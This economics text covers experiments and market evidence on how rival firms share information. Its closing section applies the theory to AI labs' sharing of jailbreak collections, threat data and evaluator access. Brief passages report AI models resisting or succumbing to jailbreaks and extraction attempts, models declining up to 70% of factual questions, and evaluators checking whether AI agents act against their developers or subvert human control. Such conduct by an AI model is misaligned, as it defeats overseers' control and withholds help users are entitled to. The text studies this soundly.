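In other experiments, players see their information before deciding whether to disclose it. As the last section explained, a firm known to be informed should end up disclosing everything, while one that might be uninformed can hide some of its information.

Ackert, Church and Sankar (1998), in *Voluntary Disclosure under Imperfect Competition*, tested this with 96 undergraduate and master's students, nearly all in business or economics. The students played 16 periods in pairs that changed every period. Each player chose how much to produce, and the price was 20 minus the pair's total output. One player, the manager, might learn a unit cost of 2, 4 or 6, each equally likely, and could then reveal it or send a question mark. The other player saw the message before choosing an output.

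In half of the sessions, both firms had the same cost. A manager who might be uninformed should then reveal a cost of 4 or 6, so that the rival produces less, and hide a cost of 2. A manager who is always informed should reveal every cost. The next table shows how often managers revealed each cost.

| Common cost | Informed 70% of the time | Informed 90% of the time | Always informed |
|---|---|---|---|
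| 2 | 16% | 57% | 28% |
| 4 | 60% | 75% | 35% |
| 6 | 92% | 100% | 53% |

Managers revealed bad news more often than good news, as predicted. But they disclosed least when they were always informed, which is when the theory predicts full disclosure. Ackert and colleagues could not explain this. They cite experiments by King and Wallin in which managers faced investors instead of a rival. Those managers did disclose fully when everyone knew they were informed and antifraud rules were in place.

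In the remaining sessions, the manager's cost applied only to their own firm, and both firms knew the rival's cost. Managers who might be uninformed should now reveal a low cost, because a rival that expects them to produce more will produce less. But they revealed costs of 2 and 6 equally often, in about 45% of cases, and a cost of 4 in about 63%.

Jansen and Pollak (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists*, ran a larger experiment with 210 students at the University of Cologne. The demand level was 240 or 300, and production cost nothing. After 20 practice periods in which both players knew demand, they played 50 periods in which either might not learn it, again with changing rivals. In most treatments, quantity setters should disclose only low demand and price setters only high demand. The next table gives the results for five of the seven treatments, in which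 any player who could learn demand did so 90% of the time.

| Firms choose | Goods | Who can learn demand | Disclose low demand | Disclose high demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Identical | One firm | 98% | 46% |
| Quantities | Identical | Both firms | 86% | 56% |
| Quantities | Differentiated | One firm | 82% | 14% |
| Prices | Differentiated | One firm | 39% | 95% |
| Prices | Differentiated | Both firms | 42% | 85% |

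The reversal between quantities and prices is good evidence that players understood how news about the market would affect their rival, but they still disclosed more than they should have. In a final period, Jansen and Pollak asked players to choose a rule before seeing demand. Of the 90 quantity setters who should have disclosed only low demand, 42 chose that rule and 39 chose to disclose everything. Jansen and Pollak suggest that some players may have felt that silence was like lying.

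One treatment separated what a message reveals about the market from what it reveals about the sender. Demand was low 90% of the time. Firm 1 learned the level of demand in only 30% of periods, while firm 2 learned it in 90%. If firm 1 says nothing, firm 2 assumes that firm 1 is uninformed and will produce cautiously. If firm 1 reveals high demand, firm 2 usually knows about the demand already, but it also learns that firm 1 will produce a lot. Firm 1 should therefore disclose only high demand. Players instead disclosed low demand 94% of the time and high demand 37% of the time.

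This matches the failure in Ackert and colleagues' sessions with firm-specific costs. In Raith's terms, players anticipated their rivals' direct adjustments to news about the market but overlooked the strategic adjustments to news about the sender. The prediction that quantity setters will share their private costs depends entirely on strategic adjustments, so it is less secure than the predictions about common demand. None of these experiments let quantity setters commit in advance to sharing private costs.

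### How players use what they learn

In the common-cost sessions, Ackert and colleagues compared the rival's output after each disclosed cost with its output after a question mark, which meant no disclosure. The predictions in the next table cover all three probabilities of being informed. The last column gives the predicted change if the rival assumed an average cost of 4 when it saw a question mark.

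| Cost disclosed | Observed change in rival's output | Predicted change | Change if silence means a cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.66 | 0 to +0.38 | +0.67 |
| 4 | +0.29 (not significant) | −0.67 to −0.29 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.51 | −1.33 to −0.96 | −0.67 |

The rivals behaved much as if silence were uninformative. They weren't badly wrong, because managers hid bad news more often than the theory predicts. Given what managers actually disclosed, silence implied an average cost of about 3.2 to 3.7.

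When the cost was specific to the manager, rivals hardly reacted. They produced 0.29 fewer units after learning that the manager's cost was 2 and 0.19 more after learning that it was 6. Both changes were in the predicted direction, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. If rivals ignored their messages, managers may have seen little point in choosing them carefully.

The players in Cologne used shared information well. When both firms set quantities, sold identical goods and were usually informed about demand, they produced 81.6 units each if both knew demand was low and 101.8 if both knew it was high, close to the predicted 80 and 100. Players who had no information and received none produced 95.0 units. The prediction was 97.5, but rivals often disclosed high demand as well as low, so the best choice was closer to 93. These players seem to have realised that a rival's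 silence made high demand somewhat more likely.

Players who privately knew that demand was high and heard nothing from their rival made 108.0 units, more than the roughly 100 implied by the model. Making 108 units is the best reply to a rival making 84, but when demand was high, silent rivals made about 95 units if they were uninformed and 108 if they were informed. The players may therefore have underestimated how many silent rivals also knew that demand was high.

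Mason and Phillips (1997), in *Information And Cost Asymmetry In Experimental Duopoly Markets*, provide better support for the theory of cost sharing. They compared markets in which both players knew each other's profitability with markets in which it was private. When the two firms had different costs, this knowledge shifted production towards the low-cost firm without changing total output. Sharing has the same effect in the earlier example with costs of 1 and 5. Players may therefore respond to a rival's cost when they know it throughout, even though Ackert and colleagues' players did not respond to occasional messages about it.

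Requiring firms to share information may also reduce how much they collect. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure on Information Acquisition*, Miwa found that players bought less information about industry-wide demand if they had to disclose it, even though having it improved their production decisions. Theory predicts this for firms that compete by setting quantities, because the information is worth less to a firm if its rival sees it too.

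### What the experimenters fixed in advance

Players in these disclosure experiments could withhold information but not lie. Jansen and Pollak's software sent either the true demand level or nothing, and Ackert and colleagues also ruled out false messages. The results therefore do not show whether rivals would report honestly to a trade association that can't check their data. In the theory, a quantity-setting firm with high costs gains by claiming that its costs are low, and a player who doesn't mind deceiving others would presumably do so.

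The experimenters also told players the demand function, the possible costs or demand levels, and how likely each firm was to be informed. A real firm must estimate all of these, and may not know whether its situation is closer to a common or a private value. The experiments can show how people respond to a known incentive to share, but not which incentive firms in a particular industry face.

Pay was modest, at about $25 for 90 minutes in Ackert and colleagues' sessions and €21 for two hours in Cologne. The reward for a correct disclosure decision was often tiny. In the Cologne treatment where both quantity setters were usually informed, hiding high demand raises expected profit by about 0.2%, or less than a tenth of a cent, if everyone plays as predicted. Disclosing low demand raises it by about 2%, or half a cent. This could explain why players disclosed low demand more reliably than they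 hid high demand.

But small rewards can't explain all of this behavior. When only one quantity setter could learn demand, players hid high demand 54% of the time with identical goods, where hiding it was worth 1.8%, and 86% of the time with differentiated goods, where it was worth only 0.9%. Some mistakes were also more expensive. In Ackert and colleagues' common-cost sessions, a manager who hid a cost of 6 lost about 14 cents, or a tenth of that period's profit, given how rivals reacted. Managers who were always informed still hid it almost half the time.

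Most of these experiments also changed the pairs every period, so players could not reward or punish a particular rival. This tests the theory more cleanly, because the theory assumes that firms meet once, but it removes the main way firms could sustain collusion.

### Does sharing lead to collusion?

Even with changing pairs, Cason found collusive prices in one condition, when firms shared information about a common cost and their goods were complements. In the other conditions, average prices fit the competitive prediction better. Buyers gain from collusion on complements. A firm that cuts the price of one complement brings customers to the seller of the other, so two firms that maximise their joint profit charge less than competitors would.

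Cason and Mason's duopolies are a more demanding test because sellers interacted repeatedly. In some states of demand, output was lower when sellers shared information, and some sellers seemed to withhold information to punish rivals who would not collude. But output was similar in the control treatments, so sharing may not have caused the reduction.

Exchanging cost data may help firms collude if it reveals that their costs are alike, but do little if it reveals that they differ. Mason and Phillips found that pairs with equal costs cooperated more when each knew the other's profitability. In *Cournot meets Bayes-Nash* (2024), pairs that stayed together for many periods colluded partially when their costs were identical and known. When costs differed at all or information was incomplete, average outputs were close to the competitive prediction.

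Firms can also share information about their past actions. In Kopányi and Kopányi-Peuker's *Endogenous information disclosure in experimental oligopolies* (2015), players set production quantities and chose whether to reveal their past output. Those who shared produced significantly less than those who did not, and used sharing to show that they wanted to cooperate. But players who refused to share produced more than players who never had the option, and Kopányi and Kopányi-Peuker found no difference in average total output. Collusion was most common when players voluntarily revealed individual figures, so a competition authority could treat such sharing as a sign of intent to collude even where it does not change average total output.

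Detailed data on rivals can also make competition fiercer. *Does Information about Competitors' Actions Increase or Decrease Competition in Experimental Oligopoly Markets?* (Huck and colleagues, 2000) tested whether such data helps firms collude or leads them to imitate one another in markets with four firms. When identical firms sell at the same price above cost, the one that produces most earns most, so firms that copy the most successful rival increase output. Demand and costs were certain, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about sharing forecasts or cost data.

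*Firm-specific information and explicit collusion in experimental oligopolies* (2016) confirms earlier findings that markets become very competitive when players see individual rivals' data but cannot talk. But when they can talk, the same data make markets less competitive and cartels more stable. Cartel members can then use the data to see who has broken an agreement.

Seeing a rival's plans doesn't necessarily help firms collude. In Roy's *Action Revision, Information and Collusion in an Experimental Duopoly Market* (2017), two players acting as firms could revise their planned output until a deadline, and only the final quantities counted. Output converged to the competitive prediction when plans were hidden, and choices were even more competitive when plans were visible.

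In *Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thöni, 2020), explicit discussion of future conduct had a much stronger effect than exchanging data on past behaviour. Data on each firm's recent behaviour, which lets firms identify and punish anyone who deviates, raised prices only slightly. A single, non-binding conversation about future plans was enough for players to divide up the market almost perfectly.

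## Evidence from real markets

Evidence from real markets is scarce, partly because firms that exchange data privately have little reason to disclose it, and good reason to hide it if the exchange is illegal. Firms also choose whether to share, so industries with an exchange may differ in other ways from those without one. When Doyle and Snyder wrote *Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry* (1999), they knew of only one earlier econometric study that used industry data. That study, by Christensen and Caves, found that pulp and paper firms were more likely to abandon a planned expansion after a rival announced one, but less likely to do so in concentrated parts of the industry.

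The cases economists can study therefore tend to be ones in which firms published data openly, a government ordered disclosure, or there was an antitrust investigation. Some researchers instead estimate a model of a market in which firms keep their information private, then simulate what would happen if they shared it. The main cases differ in what firms shared and who could see it.

| Market | Firms choose | Information | Do buyers see it? |
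|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago air routes (simulated) | Quantities | Costs | No |
| Crude oil (simulated) | Quantities | Costs | No |
| US cars | Quantities | Production plans | Yes, in a trade journal |
| Danish concrete | Prices | Past invoice prices | Yes |
| Chilean petrol | Prices | Current prices | Yes, if they look |
| Australian petrol | Prices | Current prices | No |

### Simulated exchanges of cost data

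Armantier and Richard (2003), in *Exchanges of Cost Information in the Airline Industry*, estimated a model of competition between American Airlines and United Airlines, the two main rivals at Chicago's O'Hare airport. In the model, each airline knows its own costs but not its rival's, and decides which routes to enter and how much to supply. When Armantier and Richard simulated an agreement to exchange cost data, they found that it would benefit the airlines and harm passengers only moderately.

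Both signs match the theory for firms that set quantities and have private information about their costs. But the simulation assumes that the airlines would keep competing, so it cannot show whether knowing each other's costs would help them collude.

In a companion paper, *Entry and Exchanges of Cost Information* (2003), Armantier and Richard found that the effects of sharing on welfare change sharply once firms can choose whether to enter a market. The earlier example, in which two firms set quantities and each has a unit cost of 1 or 5, shows how this can happen if each firm must also pay 5 to enter. Without sharing, a high-cost firm enters because it expects to earn 9 before the entry cost. With sharing, it stays out when its rival's cost is low, because it would earn only 4. The rival then makes 7 units alone, and the price is 8 instead of 7. On average, buyers now lose 4.31 from sharing,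 compared with 0.56 without the entry cost. Total surplus rises by 5.14 instead of 1.89, because the industry avoids some entry costs and makes fewer units at high cost.

Aryal and Zincenko's *Empirical Framework for Cournot Oligopoly with Private Information* applies a similar method to crude oil. It treats 20 oil-producing countries as firms that set quantities, and uses their monthly output from 1992 to 2019. In the model, a country produces less when its cost is high, so Aryal and Zincenko can infer how its cost varies from how its output varies. They then simulated the market 1,000 times with all costs known. In these simulations, average output rose by 7%, as noted earlier, and the average price fell by 18%. They also estimate that private information makes deadweight loss, the surplus that a market fails to realise, about 16% larger.

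A lower average price contradicts the linear theory, in which sharing leaves the average price unchanged and buyers of identical goods always lose when firms share private costs. The linear formulas fail here because they give negative output for the highest-cost countries. These countries produce nothing instead, so total output is higher than the formulas imply.

This makes the result for buyers fragile. Every country in the data produced oil in every month, so the simulated shutdowns fall outside the data used to fit the model. The method also infers low costs from high output, so it estimates that the United States has the lowest costs, although Aryal and Zincenko note that a barrel costs more to produce there than in Saudi Arabia. The model omits the option of leaving oil in the ground to sell later.

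Another objection is that many of the countries belong to OPEC, which may coordinate their output. When Aryal and Zincenko took OPEC's output as given and modelled only the other producers, they got similar results, with output rising by 9% and deadweight loss falling by 15%.

### Car makers' production plans

For decades, American car makers have announced up to six months ahead how many cars they plan to build. The trade journal *Ward's Automotive Reports* publishes the plans and their revisions, so competitors, investors and customers can read them. Doyle and Snyder compared nearly 7,000 plans from 1965 to 1995 with what General Motors (GM), Ford, Chrysler and American Motors later built.

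A high production plan could mean that a firm expects strong demand for all cars, or that its own costs are low. In theory, rivals that set quantities should produce more in the first case and less in the second.

When one carmaker planned to produce more, its rivals produced more too. When Ford's first plan for a month was 1,000 cars higher, GM raised its next plan by 196 cars. GM was about twice Ford's size, so a 10% higher plan at Ford led to a plan about 1% higher at GM. Ford also responded to GM and Chrysler, and Chrysler responded to Ford. Actual production followed the same pattern. An extra 1,000 cars in GM's plan a month ahead raised Ford's output by 86 cars, and an extra 1,000 in Ford's plan raised Chrysler's output by 211.

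Strikes are a useful comparison because they limit one firm's production without signaling weak demand. If Ford lost 100,000 cars to strikes in a month, GM built about 33,000 more than its first plan implied. So the same firms cut output when a rival announced a low plan but raised it when a strike stopped a rival's production. This is strong evidence that they distinguished news about the market from news about a rival, which the players in Ackert and colleagues' experiment mostly failed to do.

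The car makers also seem to have been reasonably honest about their plans, although nobody certified them. A car maker that wanted to mislead its rivals would understate its plans so that they cut back. But the plans overstated production by about 6% on average, partly because of strikes, bad weather and shortages of parts. Doyle and Snyder cite a similar finding by Genesove and Mullin that misreporting by members was not an important problem at the Sugar Institute, an American trade association of the 1930s.

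It is harder to show that the firms learned from each other's plans. If they all heard the same news about demand but GM revised its plans faster, Ford would appear to follow GM. Doyle and Snyder reply that the responses ran in both directions, between GM and Ford and between Ford and Chrysler. This rules out one firm always being quicker, but the firms could still have taken turns reacting first.

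In theory, firms that set quantities should conceal their forecasts, but the car makers publish theirs. They may fall under one of the exceptions described earlier, because cars are not identical and production costs may rise steeply with output. Publishing the plans is therefore not by itself evidence of collusion.

The responses do not rule out collusion either, because firms maximising their joint profit would also expand together when demand was strong. Doyle and Snyder do find evidence against some kinds of coordination. If GM had announced high production plans to warn smaller firms against expanding, those firms should have cut their output, but Ford raised its output. If the car makers did compete, the theory implies that their customers gained from the announcements, but the study did not measure prices or profits.

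### Published concrete prices

Danish concrete plants used to post list prices and then give customers confidential discounts, averaging about 25% to 31%. In October 1993, Denmark's competition authority decided to publish what 18 plants in three regions actually charged for two grades of concrete. It hoped builders would shop around and push prices down. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* that the average prices of the two grades instead rose by 15–20% within a year, while inflation was 1–2%.

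The authority released the first figures in April 1994. Between April and July, prices at four plants around Aarhus rose by 20–25%. The plants' prices had varied by up to 30% around their average, but the variation fell to 2–4%, and the largest discounts disappeared.

Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations. Construction was recovering from a recession, but concrete production in 1994 was still lower than in 1991. The plants also had spare capacity. In 1987 they produced over 50% more than in 1994 and still used only about 41% of their production capacity and 62% of their delivery capacity. Wages hardly changed, and cement became cheaper.

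The linear theory cannot explain a rise in average prices either. The published figures were also past prices, from which firms could learn little about future demand but could see exactly which plants had been giving discounts.

Suppose two plants each earn 10 a week while both charge a high price. A plant that secretly gives discounts earns 16 a week until its rival notices, after which both charge less and earn 6. A plant that looks one year ahead gains from a secret discount only if its rival takes more than about 21 weeks to notice. The authority published prices about three months (13 weeks) late, soon enough to make the discount unprofitable.

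The plants would have found it hard to set up such an exchange themselves. As Albaek and colleagues point out, a plant that wants to hide its discounts also wants to misreport its prices to a trade association. The authority solved this problem for them by collecting prices from invoices.

The study's main weakness is that it has no proper comparison group. Albaek and colleagues had no data from regions where prices stayed secret, and the authority refused to give them its data from before 1994. They could compare the published grades with the average value of all Danish concrete, which did not show the same jump. Prices also rose most around Aarhus, where the published figures covered nearly all of the local competition. They rose less in Copenhagen, where only half of the plants were included, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants had few close rivals. One would expect this pattern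 if publication caused the increase. Still, the plants may have moved some discounts to unpublished grades, in which case the figures overstate the harm to builders.

The authority stopped publishing the prices in 1996. Albaek and colleagues also cite two studies of American railways that found freight rates for grain rose after Congress required railways to disclose their contract terms.

### Petrol prices that buyers can look up

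Publishing prices can also help buyers find the cheapest seller. Whether this outweighs the help it gives to colluding firms depends on how many buyers use the information.

In 2012, Chile required petrol stations to post their prices on a government website and to update them within 15 minutes of any change. The website started with the Santiago region in March and covered the whole country by July. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2019) compares stations already on the website with stations in regions that had not yet joined, using data from six large cities from 2010 to 2013. Disclosure raised margins (the pump price minus taxes and the wholesale price) by 6.5 to 6.8 pesos per litre, or 9–10%.

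Luco explains the result with a model of two stations at opposite ends of a road. Some drivers know both prices and the rest choose a station without knowing them. If drivers like both stations equally and the stations compete, each charges a margin of

t / φ,

where t is the cost of driving the length of the road and φ (phi) is the share of drivers who know the prices. With t = 10, the margin is 40 if a quarter of drivers know the prices and 20 if half do.

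The stations may instead coordinate on a higher price. A website makes this easier, because each station can immediately see if the other undercuts it. But as more drivers learn the prices, the price the stations can sustain falls. Luco's model therefore predicts that margins will rise if stations start using the website faster than drivers do, and that the increase can reverse once enough drivers use it.

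The evidence fits this prediction. Luco had data on where people were when they looked up petrol prices on a smartphone app. Margins rose least, and sometimes fell, around stations where people searched most. Those stations were mostly in high-income areas, so poorer drivers bore more of the increase. Stations in the same city paid the same wholesale price, so they probably learned little from each other about costs. This suggests the website affected margins by making rivals' prices easier to monitor.

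Luco could compare regions on the website with regions still off it for only four months, so estimates of a lasting effect depend on the assumption that margins in different regions would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they had before 2012. Luco also had no data on how much petrol each station sold, and so could not measure the effect on profits or consumer surplus.

Disclosure has helped buyers when the information was hard to miss. *Price Uncertainty and Market Power in Retail Gasoline* examines an Italian highway where drivers had no information about the prices ahead until roadside signs listed those at the next four stations. Luco cites Rossi and Chintagunta, who studied such signs and found that margins fell by 20% on average. Luco also cites Ater and Rigbi, who found that supermarket prices in Israel fell several months after the chains had to post them online.

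The effects can also take a long time to appear. In Perth, Australia, petrol stations had to tell the authorities their prices a day in advance. Luco cites Byrne and de Roos's finding that the stations took twelve years to learn to coordinate through this system as an effective cartel. A study of only the first year or two of disclosure could miss such an effect.

### A digital price exchange closed to buyers

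Five petrol retailers in Melbourne shared their prices through a platform run by Informed Sources, a data company. Each retailer uploaded the price at each of its stations every 15 or 30 minutes and could see the others' prices. Drivers had no access to the platform. In 2014, the Australian competition authority alleged that the platform reduced competition. Coles, one of the retailers, agreed in a settlement to leave the platform and did so in April 2016.

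The settlement did not end the exchange. Informed Sources sent people to record prices at most of Coles's stations each day and passed the prices on to the other four retailers, who could still see almost everything. Coles could no longer see their prices in detail. Informed Sources also agreed to sell its data to developers of apps for drivers, but the apps available barely changed.

In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) used daily prices from the platform to study what happened next, and found that margins rose by 5.9 cents per litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at its rivals, increases of roughly half. Three of the five authors had worked on the case, two for the competition authority and one for 7-Eleven, a retailer that stayed on the platform.

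They argue that Coles benefited from being unable to react. Before it left, every retailer could respond quickly to the others, so the study treats them as setting prices at the same time. Afterwards, Coles in effect set its price first and its rivals followed. Suppose two stations stand at opposite ends of a road, all drivers know both prices, and driving the length of the road costs 10. If the stations set prices at the same time, each has a margin of 10. If one sets its price first, it knows that the other will respond to any increase by raising its own price half as much, so it loses fewer customers when it charges more. The first station's margin rises to 15 and the second's to 12.5.

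The next table compares this simple model with the estimates for Melbourne.

| | Coles, model | Coles, estimate | Rivals, model | Rivals, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | +50% | +5.9 cents | +25% | +3.4 cents |
| Market share | −25% | −33% | +25% | +45% |
| Profit | +12.5% | +4% | +56% | +38% to +77% |

The model has only two firms and wasn't fitted to Melbourne data, so the signs and ranking of its predicted effects matter more than their sizes. Both the signs and the ranking match what happened in Melbourne. Coles also began changing its prices less often than its rivals, which supports the idea that it had become slower to react. Byrne and colleagues note that Brown and MacKay predict the same pattern for online sellers whose pricing software reacts at different speeds.

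No retailer left the platform earlier, even though leaving may have been profitable, perhaps because each preferred to wait for the other to go. In the model, the firm that leaves gains 0.6, while the firm that stays gains 2.8.

The margin estimates compare Melbourne before and after Coles left, so they would be wrong if something else raised margins at the same time. Byrne and colleagues subtracted wholesale costs and found no mergers or large swings in the oil price during the period. The profit figures are less certain because they come from a model of where drivers buy petrol rather than from the retailers' accounts.

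As in Denmark and Chile, average prices rose, which pooling forecasts would not cause in the linear theory. The increase does not require collusion, because it follows from competing firms setting prices in sequence. But Byrne and colleagues show that some models of collusion predict the same pattern, so we cannot tell from the price increases alone whether the retailers were colluding.

The study also does not show that the original platform was harmless. It compares an exchange among all five retailers with one that left Coles at a disadvantage, and at least some retailers had the data throughout. Removing Coles raised margins, but closing the platform to all five retailers might have lowered them.

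## What AI labs share and which model fits

Melbourne's petrol retailers exchanged only their current prices, while AI labs exchange several kinds of information through channels that differ in who sees it. To apply the theory, we need to know what each exchange contains and what the labs compete on.

### What labs have shared with one another

The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. In March 2025 all of its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most capable models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

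- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data,
- threats, such as groups that try to steal a model or tamper with it,
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting without human control.

The six participating firms are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the firms may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to strengthen safeguards or design evaluations.

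In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged information about security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used its information-sharing agreement to develop test data for prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. It plans to try sharing information with other leading AI companies. Its announcements don't give how much each firm contributes or a required minimum, so a member may be able to receive information without sharing any, as in Vives's model.

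OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the Forum against firms that copy their models. A developer can train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation, and the labs' terms of service forbid rivals from doing this. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three labs began sharing information to detect attempts to break these terms.

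This exchange differs from the others because it can weaken an outside competitor. Suppose three firms set quantities, the price is 15 minus total output, and each firm has a unit cost of 3. If two of them stop the third from copying, which raises its unit cost to 4, each of the two gains 1.56, the third loses 3.94 and buyers lose 2.22. These figures cover only the immediate effect. If copying would have discouraged the labs from developing new models, buyers may gain from the exchange in the long run.

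In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety evaluations on each other's public models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models resisted attempts to extract their hidden instructions about as well as OpenAI's best models, but were less resistant to jailbreaks than two of OpenAI's models. The Claude models also declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more things up. Both labs switched off some external safeguards for the tests, and OpenAI warned against treating the results as exact comparisons.

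Later contacts are harder to classify because the companies have revealed little about them. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports this and Lehane's view that the talks need no antitrust waiver, but gives no details of what the labs told one another.

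Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They warned the public to move to newer encryption standards, which do not have these weaknesses, but withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They did not say whether they had shown each other their methods.

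### What governments and evaluators see

Some laws require labs to report incidents to a government rather than to rivals. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The California law exempts the reports from public records requests and requires only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. A rival therefore learns much less from a report than it would from the Forum.

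The Forum's 2026 brief warns that the two systems can interfere with each other. If a lab has to report a near miss to a regulator because it told other labs about it, it will tell other labs less.

Outside evaluators see more than rivals or regulators do. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR examined the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

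Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but it can require redactions in certain categories. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as computing and training information, would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive.

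METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The conclusion was published, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. When a committee of the British parliament asked why, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the material could accelerate other AI developers. White refused to give the committee the full report and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

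In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements on narrower terms with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

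Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can publish results only about released models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Critics doubt that the evaluators will see enough. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI staff's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees.

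An evaluator that works at several labs resembles the outside agency in Li's model, except that it does not pass each lab's data to the others. Rivals learn only what the evaluator publishes, and they learn it whether or not they admit evaluators themselves.

### Hazards, capabilities and know-how

We can sort this information into three kinds by what a rival learns from it. News about a hazard that all labs face is common-value information. A lab's results on its own models are largely private-value information. A safety method is know-how, which changes what the recipient can do.

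| Exchange | Who receives the information | Main kind |
|---|---|---|
| Forum: jailbreaks and threats | Member firms | Common hazard |
| Forum: capabilities of concern | Member firms | Own capability, common hazard |
| Forum: safety protocols and test data | Member firms | Know-how |
| Attempts to copy models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Common hazard |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's cross-tests | Everyone | Results on each lab's own models |
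| Incident reports | Governments | Common hazard |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | US government, and the public in outline | Common hazard, own capability |
| Outside evaluations | Evaluators, and the public after redactions | All three |

Disclosing a jailbreak can share more than one kind of information. A prompt that works on several labs' models is a common hazard, while one that works on only one lab's models reveals that lab's weakness to rivals. If the lab also discloses the filter that blocks the prompt, it shares know-how.

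Capability results are the hardest to place, because they also show rivals what is possible. Suppose lab A finds that a new training approach works, which makes its unit cost x points lower than expected. Labs A and B sell identical products and set quantities, and each makes 4 units on average. If A keeps quiet, it makes 4 + x/2 and B makes 4. If A discloses the result, B learns that A will expand. B may also learn that its own cost is lower than it thought, by λ (lambda) points for every point of A's. A then makes

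q_A = 4 + (2 − λ)x/3.

Disclosure therefore raises A's expected profit only if λ is below 1/2. At λ = 0 the result is purely private news, and B cuts output as A expands. At λ = 1 it is a common value, and B expands too. Total output rises by (1 + λ)x/3 with disclosure and by x/2 without it, so buyers gain from disclosure exactly when λ is above 1/2, and in this example A and its buyers never both gain.

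Nobody has measured λ for AI labs, and it probably depends on the detail disclosed. Rivals learn from a test score that something works, and may learn how it was done from a description of the training run. Anthropic allowed METR to publish how fast its models were improving but withheld much of the evidence about why. The theory predicts this of a firm that wants rivals to know it is strong without helping them catch up. But the choice is weak evidence of that motive, because Anthropic also presents the evaluations as a way to be publicly accountable.

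METR's two reports fit the same pattern. The labs redacted little of importance from the report on the risk of misbehaving AI agents, a hazard they all face, while Anthropic redacted much more from the report on its research speed. But the reports covered different questions under different terms, so the kind of information may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Giving away a safety method

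In the basic model, sharing changes what firms know about demand and costs but not the demand and costs themselves. Sharing a safety method does not fit this model, because if lab A gives lab B a cheaper way to make an AI model safe enough to sell, B's cost falls.

In the earlier example, two firms set quantities, the price is 15 minus total output, and A's unit cost is 1 while B's is 5. Both firms know these costs. The next table shows what happens if A gives B a method that lowers B's cost to 1.

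| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A's output | 6 | 4.67 |
| B's output | 2 | 4.67 |
| Price | 7 | 5.67 |
| A's profit | 36 | 21.78 |
| B's profit | 4 | 21.78 |
| Consumer surplus | 32 | 43.56 |

A loses 14.2, B gains 17.8 and buyers gain 11.6. A would not give the method away but would sell it for a fee between 14.2 and 17.8. But if B's original cost were 7, sharing would lower the labs' joint profit by 1.3, so no fee could make both better off.

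A may still give the method away if an accident at B would hurt A too. Suppose that without the method, an accident at B may close the market to both labs for the season. If the method also halves or removes B's cost disadvantage, sharing it makes B a stronger rival, so in the example A gains only if the chance of such an accident exceeds about 40%. If the method prevents the accident without lowering B's cost, A gains from sharing however small the chance is.

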